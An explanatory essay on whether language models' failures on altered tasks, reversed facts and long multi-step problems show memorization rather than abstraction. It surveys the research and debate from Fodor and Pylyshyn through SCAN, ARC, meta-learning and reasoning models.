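# Altered tasks, the reversal curse and multi-step failures as evidence that language models memorize

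## Three kinds of test and the conclusion drawn from them

A large language model, the kind of computer program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, leading AI systems now pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine and answer PhD-level science questions as well as specialists. The same systems still fail at some basic tasks.

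Since 2023 researchers have studied whether memorization might explain this unevenness. In this debate, *memorization* means that a model scores highly on a task because its training data contained the same or closely similar material. The alternative is *abstraction*, in which the model has a representation of the underlying rule and can apply it when the rule's parameters, symbols or setting change. Both can produce the same score on an ordinary exam, so researchers have turned to other tests, mainly of three kinds, to distinguish them.

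One kind of test alters a familiar task. Most people add in base 10, where a column that reaches ten carries over. In base 9 it carries over at nine, so 27 + 35 is 63 instead of 62. Anyone who understands why we carry can add in base 9, if slowly. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) altered 11 tasks in this way and found that the models of the time did consistently worse on the altered versions. The usual form of such a task is called the *default task*, and the altered form is its *counterfactual variant*, though "counterfactual" here doesn't refer to causal "what if" reasoning.

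Researchers also test whether a model can reverse a fact it has learned. A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space can say who the first woman in space was. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is named for the failure it demonstrated, in which a model trained on a sentence in one order often cannot answer a question that reverses it.

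The third kind of test adds steps to a task. Someone who can multiply two-digit numbers on paper can, with patience, multiply four-digit numbers too, because the longer calculation repeats the same small operations. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found in *Faith and Fate* that language models' accuracy on such problems fell from nearly perfect to zero as the problems grew. A *compositional task* chains simpler operations, each using the results of earlier ones, and its *depth* is the length of its longest chain of dependent steps.

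### What a model learns and what the prompt supplies

In training, software compares the model's prediction of the next word with the word that follows, and adjusts the model's weights (the strengths of the connections in its network) to make that word more likely. This procedure rewards good prediction, however the model arrives at it. A general rule for addition improves prediction, but so does a method that works only in base 10, if nearly all the sums in the text are in base 10. What the model learns therefore depends largely on the *training distribution*, the kinds of text and tasks in the training data and how often each occurs. Wu and colleagues define a task's default conditions as those that apply in most written examples of the task. They claim only that base 9 is unusual in the data, not that it is missing.

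*Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data after the main training. Researchers who fine-tune a model on invented facts about invented people know exactly which sentences about those people the model was trained on, and in what order. A model can also receive information *in context*, through the prompt, which does not change its weights. This distinction matters for the reversal curse because a model that cannot reverse a fact from its training can reverse the same fact when the prompt contains it.

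Models also differ in how much they write before answering. A *chain of thought* is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer. If it writes none, it has to combine any facts or steps inside the network, which researchers call *latent reasoning*. The models of 2023 could write out steps when prompted. Developers train the later *reasoning models*, usually by reinforcement learning (which rewards successful outputs), to produce a long chain of thought by default. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits these models with particular gains in mathematics, coding and science, so a result from 2023 may not hold for them.

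### Four things called memorization

Writers on this subject use "memorization" to mean at least four different things, and a test that rules out one may not rule out the others. Addition can illustrate each meaning.

In the strictest sense, memorization means *verbatim recall*. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) defines this as the exact reproduction of strings from the training data, and notes that the definition misses subtler forms. Researchers test for it by giving the model the opening of a training passage and checking whether it continues the passage word for word. A model could recite a page of an arithmetic textbook without being able to add.

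A model might instead hold a *stored input-output table*. For example, it might store "65" as the answer to "48 + 17" and produce it however someone words the question. It can do this without storing any passage of text verbatim. *FictionalQA* (2025), a study that separates learning facts from copying documents, notes that models very often learn a fact without memorizing any document that contains it. A table is plausible for two-digit numbers, which form only 8,100 ordered pairs, but five-digit numbers form 8.1 billion, so a model that adds those reliably must be doing something else. The simplest test is to keep some pairs out of training and see whether the model can still add them.

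A model that has learned a *narrow procedure*, a method that works only under a task's familiar conditions, would pass that check. For example, a model that has learned to carry at ten can add numbers it has never seen and will make mistakes only in base 9. New questions of the same type cannot reveal this limit, so Wu and colleagues changed the rule and not just the numbers.

Finally, *reliance on frequent patterns* is a matter of degree. Wu and colleagues cite work by Razeghi and others in which models did significantly better at operations on numbers that occurred more often in the training data. The rules of arithmetic are the same for common and rare numbers, so this gap suggests that the models' performance depends partly on frequency. *Memory Dial* (2026) summarizes related findings that models recall frequent or duplicated patterns more reliably than rare ones, and that the effect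 grows with model size.

A single wrong answer seldom shows which of these is responsible. A model that answers 62 to the base-9 sum above may be carrying at ten instead of nine, or it may be giving 62 because that result is far more common. For the same reason, the absence of the test questions from the training data is a weak defence of a high score. It rules out verbatim recall and a stored table, but the model could still be using a narrow procedure.

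### What scales of general intelligence would count

This matters beyond the technical details because people use test scores to judge how close a model is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. Two prominent scales treat a model that is strong only on familiar forms of a task quite differently.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, grade systems by performance and classify them as narrow or general. The performance levels are Emerging (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person), Competent (at least the 50th percentile of adults with the relevant skill), Expert (at least the 90th), Exceptional (at least the 99th) and Superhuman. A general system's rating depends on its minimum performance across most cognitive tasks, so excellent results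 on a few tasks do not raise it. Morris and colleagues rated the 2023 chatbots Emerging overall, but Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding.

On this scale, failure in base 9 would count against a system in two ways. A tester can deny a system a level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Morris and colleagues also consider the ability to learn new skills essential to generality, and working under a newly stated rule is a small instance of that. It is harder to say how much the failure would matter, because they want test tasks that people value in real life, and base-9 addition is hardly one. They also expect the pass mark to be very high but probably below 100%, and they don't specify a figure.

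Treating systems as either narrow or general causes a further difficulty. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized this two-way division and proposed five levels of generality, based on the breadth of tasks that a system masters. A model that is excellent at the default task and mediocre at the variant is a good example of their point, since neither "narrow" nor "general" describes it.

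*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard for AGI at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities taken from a leading theory of human intelligence, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 reached 27% and GPT-5 reached 57%. The altered task fits best under On-the-Spot Reasoning, the ability to solve novel problems for which learned habits and schemas are not enough. GPT-4 scored 0 of the 10 points for this ability. GPT-5 scored 7, losing two points on induction (finding the rule behind a set of cases) and one on adaptation (working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback).

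A model that was strong only on familiar forms could thus lose those ten points and keep many of the others. GPT-4 received full marks for arithmetic and zero for novel problems. To guard against developers who train on test material, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that evaluators rephrase the questions or substitute similar ones. That would catch verbatim recall and might catch a stored table, but it would miss a narrow procedure, because the rule stays the same. Neither of the other two kinds of test corresponds to a single part of this scale. Long problems draw on mathematics, planning and working memory. Long-term memory has two scores, one for storing new information and one for retrieving what is stored, and neither expressly covers recall of a known fact in the reverse direction.

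*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later framework from Google DeepMind, recommends private test sets because a system that has already seen "solutions or strategies" for the test items gives poor evidence of general intelligence. Read broadly, "strategies" covers the habit of carrying at ten in addition problems as well as leaked answers.

### The argument and where its critics part from it

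The suspicion behind the three tests is older than ChatGPT. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet argued, in the summary given by *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), that benchmarks measure skill, and that enough training data can buy skill without any general capacity to reason. Applied to language models, the argument runs as follows:

1. The model scores highly on the familiar form of a task.
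2. The altered form needs the same rule.
3. The model's score falls on the altered form.
4. So the high score rests on something tied to the familiar form.
5. So the high score should not count as general ability.

Wu and colleagues claim less than this. Their models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, and they conclude that performance depends *at least in part* on behavior specific to the default conditions. They consider a high score on a standard test insufficient evidence of a full general capacity, but their view allows that the models may have some general capacity.

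Few people dispute premise 1. Premise 2 is easier to dispute, because two tasks can share a rule and still differ in difficulty. For example, a critic may think that base-9 addition is harder for people as well as for models, and so deny that the altered task makes the same demands. Wu and colleagues accept that the comparison supports their reading only if the two versions are similarly hard. The model may also have misunderstood the instruction, so they add a *comprehension check*, an easier question that tests whether the model has understood the changed condition, such as which number follows a given one in base 9. Burnell and colleagues caution more generally that quirks in a task's format can raise or lower scores for both humans and machines, and they recommend giving people the same tests under the same conditions.

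Anyone who believes newer models have closed the gap denies premise 3 only for those models, so the claim about 2023 could still be true.

Step 4 is an inference, and it is weakest for the multi-step problems. Suppose a model has the right general rule and applies it correctly at 99% of steps, with errors that are independent and never corrected. It will complete a 10-step problem about 90% of the time and a 100-step problem about 37% of the time, even though it uses the same rule for both. Dziri and colleagues propose this kind of accumulating error as one of two hypotheses, the other being that models match patterns from training. A falling score alone is not enough to distinguish between them.

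Another critic accepts step 4 but objects when people infer from it that language models are incapable of abstraction in principle. If the training data contained very little base-9 arithmetic, the model may well have learned a narrow procedure, but the cause would be the data, and richer training might fix it. The five steps don't show that models are incapable of abstraction in principle, and much of the disagreement over these experiments is about that further claim.

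Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig most plainly oppose step 5. According to Morris and colleagues, they argued in 2023 that the leading models were already AGI, because generality is the key property and the models could handle such a wide range of topics and tasks. Morris and colleagues reply that breadth without reliable performance is not enough. But their own framework is also hard to reconcile with step 5. They hold that a definition of AGI should concern what a system can do and not how it does it, so it makes no difference what a high score rests on. Failures on altered tasks still count against a system, whatever causes them. Someone who takes this view can go straight from premise 3 to a lower rating without step 4. Hendrycks and colleagues can't do this as easily, at least for On-the-Spot Reasoning, because they define that ability partly by what the solver does not rely on.

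The reversal curse fits this pattern poorly because it doesn't cast doubt on a high score for some general skill. A model that can name Tom Cruise's mother has memorized a fact, and a factual question requires nothing more. The model can also apply the rule that if A is B then B is A, and does so readily when the sentence is in the prompt. The problem is that training stored the fact in a way that lets the model retrieve it in only one direction. Berglund and colleagues describe this as a failure to generalize beyond the training data. It may be one, but it is a flaw in how models learn facts and does not show that success on some other task reflected memorization rather than skill.

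## The case that the failures show a lack of abstraction

Some researchers think that language models fail on altered tasks, reversed facts and long problems for the same reason. In their view, a model has no general rules to apply, only patterns tied to its training data, and these patterns fail when a task differs from that data. The argument began as a dispute about the human mind, decades before large language models existed.

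### Systematicity

In the 1980s many psychologists took up *connectionism*, the theory that the mind is a network of simple units that learns by changing the strengths of the connections between them. Language models are networks of this general kind. Fodor and Pylyshyn made a famous objection to the theory in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They observed that anyone who can say in English that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. They called this property *systematicity*, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others.

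Someone who learned English from an enormous phrase book could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Real speakers can say both because they build sentences from parts. Anyone who knows the pattern "noun phrase, verb, noun phrase" and the words "John", "loves" and "the girl" can form both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thoughts must have recombinable parts too, and that the same holds for inference. A mind that can conclude that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store", and also from a version with four people, should be able to do so from a version with three.

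In the connectionist networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn discussed, the unit for one thought need not share any part with the unit for a closely related thought, so a network can have either thought without the other. They accepted that someone could build a network that happened to be systematic, but objected that the design does nothing to make it so, which makes gaps "the unmarked case", or what to expect by default. A language model that adds well in base 10 and badly in base 9 seems to have such a gap.

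The argument fits the other failures less well. Being able to think that Mary Lee is Tom's mother is different from knowing that she is, and a model with the reversal curse handles the reversed sentence easily when it is in the prompt. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves also made allowances for limited resources. On their account, people struggle with "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved" because it overloads them, even though their grammar is intact. A defender of language models could explain failures at long multiplication in the same way.

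### The SCAN experiments

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested the idea on networks that were then among the best at machine translation. They created SCAN, a small artificial language with 13 words and 20,910 possible commands, each with one correct sequence of actions. "Jump thrice" means JUMP JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" means turning left and then jumping. The networks were *recurrent*, meaning they read a command one word at a time, unlike the transformers behind today's language models. Lake and Baroni tried 180 configurations, trained nearly all of them five times, and varied which commands they kept out of training.

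| Commands kept for the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random 20% of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on that command alone | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on that command alone | 1.2% |

The random test rules out a stored table of answers. One network still got about 93% of new commands right after seeing only 4% of the language, which Lake and Baroni called an important positive result. On longer commands, the networks failed partly because they stopped too early. When the experimenters supplied the correct output length, the best score rose to 60.2%, still far from mastery.

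The "jump" test comes closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. The networks were trained on "walk twice", "run twice" and many similar combinations, but on "jump" only by itself, and they almost never carried out commands like "jump twice" correctly. They did far better with "turn left" because the action of turning left also occurs in commands such as "walk left", so the training data included examples of it in combination. Even then they made odd mistakes. For example, one network carried out "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left".

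Lake and Baroni then added some combinations with "jump" to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining combinations reached 38.3% with 8 examples, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. They took this gradual improvement as further evidence that the model had not learned a rule, since they expected a system with rules to show "all-or-nothing" behavior.

They also anticipated an obvious reply, that any learning system does badly when the test differs from the training data. Whether it does differ, they answered, depends on how the system represents the data. They wrote the rule for "twice" as follows:

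translate(*x* twice) = translate(*x*) translate(*x*)

For a system that has learned the rule for "*x* twice", "jump" is one more value of *x*, so the test looks much like the training. The test looks new only to a system that tracks which words occur together. Much of the later disagreement about language models is about this difference. Critics who blame the training data are usually counting surface forms, while Lake and Baroni would say that a learner shouldn't need to see every form.

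Researchers dispute how much SCAN establishes. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), written in response, argued that the task does not necessarily test strong generalization. Lake and Baroni also had doubts about the first design, so with João Loula they devised new tests in *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), which asked networks to combine familiar words in new ways. According to the survey in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), they found considerably more generalization but still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally. The survey also reports that convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones but made unsystematic errors. Since the design of the network made a difference, we can't assume that results from recurrent networks apply to transformers.

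In the original SCAN paper, Lake and Baroni suggested a possible solution: training a network on many small environments with similar rules. They succeeded with this kind of training in 2023, which makes it hard to read the SCAN failures as evidence of a limit on neural networks in general.

### From a gap in scores to a missing rule

The rule for "twice" illustrates the inference behind this position. If a system has learned a rule with a variable in it, changing the variable's value should not affect its accuracy. A model whose accuracy collapses when the number base changes from 10 to 9 presumably has only a narrow procedure for base 10.

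This is a good argument when the change doesn't make the task harder. Replacing "walk" with "jump" adds no difficulty, so it is a cleaner test than switching to base 9, which may be harder even for someone who knows the rule.

The absence of a gap between a model's scores on the standard and altered tasks proves even less. A model might do well in base 9 because it has the general rule, or because its developers added many base-9 sums to its training data. People who think the failures show a lack of abstraction are therefore not much impressed when a newer model passes an old test.

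### Why more data might hide the defect

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) gives the most general version of this worry. It argues that training data or built-in knowledge can make a system skilled in a way that masks how well it generalizes. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, which takes into account how much knowledge and experience a system needed, how different the new tasks are from those it had already seen, and how wide a range of tasks it covers. By this definition, if two systems have the same score, the one that needed less knowledge and experience is more intelligent.

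To measure this, he created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few colored grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. These examples are the solver's only experience with each rule.

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati thinks language models perform "universal approximate retrieval" instead of reasoning (*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, 2024). A database returns exactly what someone stored in it, whereas a language model builds a likely continuation word by word, mixing material from many sources. It can therefore write text that nobody has written before, so a new answer doesn't prove that the model reasoned.

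Kambhampati's evidence came from planning problems, in particular Blocks World, where the solver must find a series of moves to rearrange stacks of blocks. GPT-4 solved about 30% of these. His group then renamed the objects and actions without changing the logic. GPT-4's accuracy fell sharply, although standard planning programs have no trouble with the renamed problems. Renaming is perhaps the purest version of the altered task, since every step of the solution stays the same.

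Kambhampati accepted that fine-tuning on many planning problems might raise the scores, but he thought it would only turn planning into a memory task. He compared this to the interview question "Why are manhole covers round?" Interviewers may have learned something about the first candidates who heard it, but today they mostly learn who has studied lists of interview questions.

This argument risks ruling out any score as evidence in the model's favor if it treats a failure as showing that the model lacks the rule, and a later success as showing only that it has seen more examples. Kambhampati partly avoids the problem with the renaming test, which a retrieval system should fail and a planner should pass. Chollet avoids it in principle by considering the model's preparation as well as its score, but this is hard to do for a commercial model whose training data is secret.

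The same reasoning leads to the claim that a model of this kind does not belong on any tier of general intelligence, even the lowest. Scales such as the one by Morris and colleagues grade what a system can do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, notes that Chollet's approach rejects the assumption that intelligence is a quantity of performance. On this view, a score that came from training data measures something other than general intelligence.

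Still, Chollet's definition doesn't quite justify "no tier". Efficiency comes in degrees, so a model that learns new skills inefficiently would get a low rating rather than none. Denying it any rating requires the further claim that it lacks some mechanism that general intelligence requires. The comparison also shows a risk in Chollet's approach, which is that a test built around one class of puzzle ends up measuring aptitude for that class.

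### Marcus and Mitchell on the specific results

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks language models are missing a mechanism. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) he had criticized neural networks for lacking operations over variables, and he saw the reversal curse as the same error, one that "has endured for decades". He wrote that a system has "no business running all the world's software" if it knows that Tom is Mary Lee's son but can't work out without special prompting that Mary Lee is Tom's mother. He concluded that the field needs new ideas, perhaps neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

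That argument seems to rely too heavily on the reversal curse. Berglund and colleagues called the curse "a basic failure of logical deduction" in an early abstract. In a later abstract, they dropped the phrase and described a failure to generalize a common pattern in the training data. The weaker wording fits the evidence better, since the models can make the deduction when the fact is given in the prompt.

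The blogger Scott Alexander objected that models keep improving, and that later versions of GPT had fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. In a reply that Alexander quotes in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Marcus granted that the chance of a correct answer had gone up "for any given example", but he saw no reason to think that the underlying problem had gone away. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, he again called the point about improvement true as far as it went. His position is consistent, but fixing individual examples can't refute it.

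Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, makes a more cautious case. She worries that a model can reach a correct answer through the wrong rule, and her group found that reasoning models sometimes solved analogy-like visual puzzles through "surface-level 'shortcuts'". In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), she accepted that reasoning models are more accurate than their predecessors. She compared them to AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structure, which works although nobody knows exactly which statistical associations it uses. But she also wants "the right answer for the right reason", because otherwise people can't tell when to trust the system. Her argument is about reliability and doesn't require that language models be incapable of abstraction.

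### How the position changed after reasoning models

Kambhampati's view has changed the most visibly. In 2024 he wrote that nothing he had read, verified or done gave him a compelling reason to believe that language models reason or plan. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of their standard Blocks World problems and DeepSeek's R1 solved 97%, against 34.6% for GPT-4. The new models also made the first real progress on the renamed problems.

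Kambhampati and colleagues kept the retrieval view but revised it for reasoning models. Developers train these models largely on problems whose answers a program can check. The model produces many attempts, the program picks out those that reach a correct answer, and training makes such attempts more likely. Kambhampati and colleagues described this as "compiling reasoning into retrieval", meaning that the rigor comes from the checking program and the model learns the results. They wrote that "the jury is still out" on whether reasoning models had got beyond approximate retrieval.

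By July 2026, Kambhampati was describing approximate retrieval to Quanta Magazine as a working hypothesis. He placed it "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching. He thought that most of the time the models "probably are not learning the algorithm" and that training sets an "inference horizon", a number of steps beyond which they fail. Newer models can complete more steps before failing. His wording allowed for exceptions that his 2024 article did not.

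Some evidence counts more strongly against retrieval. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that the amount a recent Gemini model wrote before answering planning tasks grew in proportion to the complexity of the plan. The study concludes that the model carries out a step-by-step algorithm. Kambhampati would object to the evidence that comes from reading the model's written steps, because his lab found that replacing correct steps with irrelevant ones did not hurt performance on a formal task. This objection doesn't apply to the growth in length, which can be measured without interpreting the steps, but a longer plan might require more text whether the model retrieves it or computes it.

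Chollet has responded by building harder tests. After reasoning models nearly reached the maximum score on the original ARC, he and his colleagues released a second version, and a third followed in 2026. *PotARCin* (2026) instead returns to the original puzzles to test whether a model that has found a rule can also use it in closely related applications. This applies the central inference to a rule that the model has only just worked out.

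Marcus has acknowledged the models' achievements. In 2025, just after reasoning models matched gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote that even very successful mathematicians might list such a medal on their CVs all their lives. They conceded that the problems are hard, but nothing about how the models solve them.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI finds the question unproductive and would rather discuss what the models can do than what lies behind it. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, keeps the question but avoids the dispute over words. He wants a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls this reasoning.

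### What would refute the view

Better scores alone would not refute Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that thought needs structured representations. *Systematicity redux* describes the dilemma they posed for neural networks. A network that isn't systematic fails as a theory of thought, and one that is systematic because it contains structured representations merely implements the theory they already held. Only a network that was systematic without such structure would prove them wrong. A language model that passed every altered task might therefore support their theory, because its success could depend on structured representations.

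In Lake and Baroni's "jump" test, a network would show abstraction by learning a new word in isolation and immediately using it correctly in every familiar construction. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, a system would need to learn unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as people do. High scores on ARC are evidence of this ability, but weaker evidence if the developers trained the model on many similar puzzles.

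Kambhampati's experiments imply a stricter standard, under which a system that can plan should do equally well when the names change, keep working as the problems grow, and recognize when a problem has no solution. The reasoning models of early 2025 still fell short on all three, and they sometimes answered unsolvable problems with an impossible plan and arguments that it was valid.

To satisfy Marcus, a model would have to draw the reverse conclusion for facts in general, including those its training data gives in only one direction. Mitchell would require a model to solve her puzzles by the rule their designers intended. This is harder to test with scores of any kind, because researchers would need some way to check which rule produced the answer.

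## The case that the failures come from training data or from the tests

Researchers on the other side of this dispute accept that the models failed, but attribute the failures to the training or the tests. Some think that models do badly at skills they had little training on, and that better training would fix this. Others think the tests may be harder than they look, or may penalise models for the kinds of mistakes that people also make.

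### Failures that follow the training data

Some of Wu and colleagues' results fit the training-data explanation. All four of their models added better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. Bases 9 and 11 are closer to base 10, but 8 and 16 are common in computing, so the models had probably seen more of them. With altered guitar tunings, GPT-4 did best on "drop-D", a popular alternative to standard tuning. Wu and colleagues call this a "memorization-like effect", but we would expect the same of any learner that improves with practice.

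Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, generalize this diagnosis. Critics have long faulted neural networks for failing to combine familiar parts in new ways, learn from a few examples and reason in several steps. Irie and Lake argue that a network needs both an incentive to improve these skills and a chance to practise them. Ordinary training on SCAN provided neither, because it did not reward a network for being able to combine a word that had appeared only in isolation with other words. Reverse training applies a similar idea to the reversal curse by adding reversed text to a model's training data.

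Irie and Lake review a remedy called *meta-learning*, or learning to learn. It builds on the SCAN paper's suggestion to train a network on many small environments, so that the network practises picking up new tasks.

### Meta-learning for compositionality

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tried this on the weakness they had exposed with SCAN. In their method, *meta-learning for compositionality* (MLC), each training episode is a puzzle in a small invented language. The network sees 14 phrases with their meanings, which are rows of colored circles, and has to translate 10 other phrases.

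In one such language "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. The other words are instructions:

- "Fep" repeats the circle before it three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red.
- "Blicket" puts the circle after it between two copies of the circle before it, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green.
- "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red.

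A solver who has worked this out can translate "wif blicket dax kiki lug" as blue, green, red, green.

Each episode has its own rules and word meanings, so memorizing that "dax" means red in one episode doesn't help in the next. The ability to work out the words from the examples and combine them is useful in all 100,000 episodes. After training, Lake and Baroni froze the network's weights, so it could learn a new language only from the examples it was given. The network was a standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model, and no built-in symbolic rules.

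Lake and Baroni kept the language described above out of training, then tested both the network and people on it. The 25 people included in the results gave the answer that the rules require 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when that answer was longer than any in the examples. The network scored 82.4% and 77.8% when Lake and Baroni sampled from its possible answers. When they took the most probable answer instead, the most systematic of their trained networks made no mistakes.

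The network also made errors like those people make, such as translating every word into exactly one circle, but Lake and Baroni had mixed such errors into the training answers at about the rate they had observed in people. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a standard network can learn to use new words systematically than that its mistakes have the same causes as human ones.

On SCAN's "jump" test, an ordinary transformer got more than 99% of the commands wrong. MLC, which in this case repeatedly reassigned the meanings of the words during training, reduced the error rate to 0.22%. On COGS, a test that requires translating English sentences into logical formulas, it reduced the error rate on new words and new uses of words from 6.08% to 0.87%. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that, after meta-learning, a network could handle combinations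 of colors and animals that were missing from its examples. Like people, the network learned better when the trials came in blocks than when they were mixed.

Lake and Baroni report that the MLC network got every item wrong on SCAN's test of longer action sequences and on three COGS tests with new and more complex sentence structures. They conclude that meta-learning works when a new episode resembles the practice episodes, but does not by itself enable a standard network to generalize beyond them. The network can't produce an output symbol that was absent from its training, and nobody has tested it on the full complexity of a natural language. They also acknowledge that children don't learn to speak by solving thousands of grammar puzzles, though children do get better at learning words as they grow.

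### What else an altered task demands

A model that has the general rule could still fail an altered task because of something else the task requires. Wu and colleagues tried to match the difficulty of their paired tasks but concede that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. Critics of *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper about long puzzles, objected that some models had run out of room to write their answers.

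The best-documented case concerns analogies between strings of letters. In a typical problem, the model is given an invented alphabet that begins x, y, l, k, w, b, f, z, t, n. It is shown that "x y l k" becomes "x y l w" and must change "b f z t" in the same way. The answer is "b f z n", because the last letter moves one place forward in the invented alphabet. Two groups of researchers had found that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse with shuffled alphabets, and concluded that the models' earlier success at analogies depended on similar material in their training data.

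Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, offered another explanation. Solving these problems requires counting to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models count badly. GPT-4 did clearly worse than people on the shuffled problems. A version that could write and run code, which it used mainly to look up the letters' positions, did about as well as people. Nearly half of this version's errors followed a different but valid rule, as did 39% of people's errors in one of the earlier studies.

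The comparison doesn't isolate counting, however. Webb and colleagues told the plain model to give only its answer, while the version with code could also write out its reasoning. They also asked that version again whenever it declined to answer. Some of the improvement may have come from the written steps. A critic could add that a system with a general idea of "next in the list" shouldn't need a program to find the next letter. Even so, GPT-4 found the right analogies once it had help with the positions, so its earlier failures don't show that it couldn't find them.

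### Competence, performance and fair comparisons

Linguists and psychologists distinguish between *competence*, an underlying ability, and *performance*, what someone does with it on a particular occasion. A nervous student may fail an exam on material she knows. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf argue in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) that models can also fail tests of abilities they have. They call the assumption that a failed test always means a missing competence *auxiliary oversight*.

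The way a tester asks a question can also affect whether a model fails. A tester can ask a model outright whether a sentence is grammatical, or compare the probabilities it gives to a correct sentence and an almost identical incorrect one. The direct question also requires the model to make a judgment about language, which is a separate skill. According to *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025), Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank showed that extra demands like this can hide a model's abilities.

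Differences in test conditions also complicate comparisons with people, as Andrew Lampinen of Google DeepMind argued in 2023. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), citing his work, notes that human participants often receive instructions, practice trials and attention checks, while the model gets the question without preparation. Lampinen wants testers to match the conditions more carefully.

Lake and Baroni gave the people in their experiment a lot of help. Participants had to pass a quiz on the instructions, practised on the examples with corrections, and could still see the examples during the test. Lake and Baroni excluded five of the original 30 people for failing attention checks, then dropped 13% of the remaining data because the participants had not completed the practice correctly within three attempts. The 80.7% is therefore a score for attentive people who had mastered the practice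 material. The MLC network also had plenty of practice, but a chatbot given base-9 addition in a single prompt has had nothing comparable.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a possible double standard. Linguists tend to excuse the errors people make on complicated sentences, as Fodor and Pylyshyn did, and still credit those people with full knowledge of the grammar. Yet testers may expect near-perfect scores from a model before they credit it with the same knowledge. We could correct this by excusing some of the model's errors or by counting people's errors too.

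### People on familiar and unfamiliar logic problems

People do make such errors in logic. For example, someone might argue that all students read and some people who read also write essays, so some students write essays. This argument is invalid because the readers who write essays might not be students, but it sounds fine. If we replace "write essays" with "are professors", far fewer people accept the argument, although its form is the same. Psychologists call this *belief bias*. In a 1983 study by Jonathan Evans and others, participants accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable.

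The *Wason selection task* is even closer to an altered-task experiment. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and people are asked which ones they must turn over to check the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, since a D behind the 7 would break the rule, but most people choose D and 3. They do much better on a version with the same logic, where the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16".

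In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave newly written problems of these kinds to people and to five language models, including GPT-3.5. Both people and models judged arguments more accurately when the believable answer was also the logical one. On the Wason problems, people did no better than chance overall, and a bonus payment for correct answers made no significant difference. The models generally did better, but they too were more accurate with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones. Their mix of mistakes on these problems differed somewhat from people's.

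Lampinen and colleagues cite a study in which mathematics students and academic mathematicians got less than 50% on the arbitrary version of the Wason task. Mathematicians know that "if D then 3" does not mean "if 3 then D", so their low score must have some other cause. A model's low score might also have another cause, so a gap in scores does not by itself show that the model lacks the rule.

But people and models may have similar scores for different reasons. As Lampinen and colleagues point out, the models may have copied human mistakes from human text. Alternatively, people and models may both have learned to favor believable conclusions because these are usually true. Human reasoning would be a good guide to the models' reasoning only if the second explanation were right. These experiments also don't show how far people's accuracy would fall in base-9 addition, where some models tested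 by Wu and colleagues went from nearly perfect accuracy to nearly zero.

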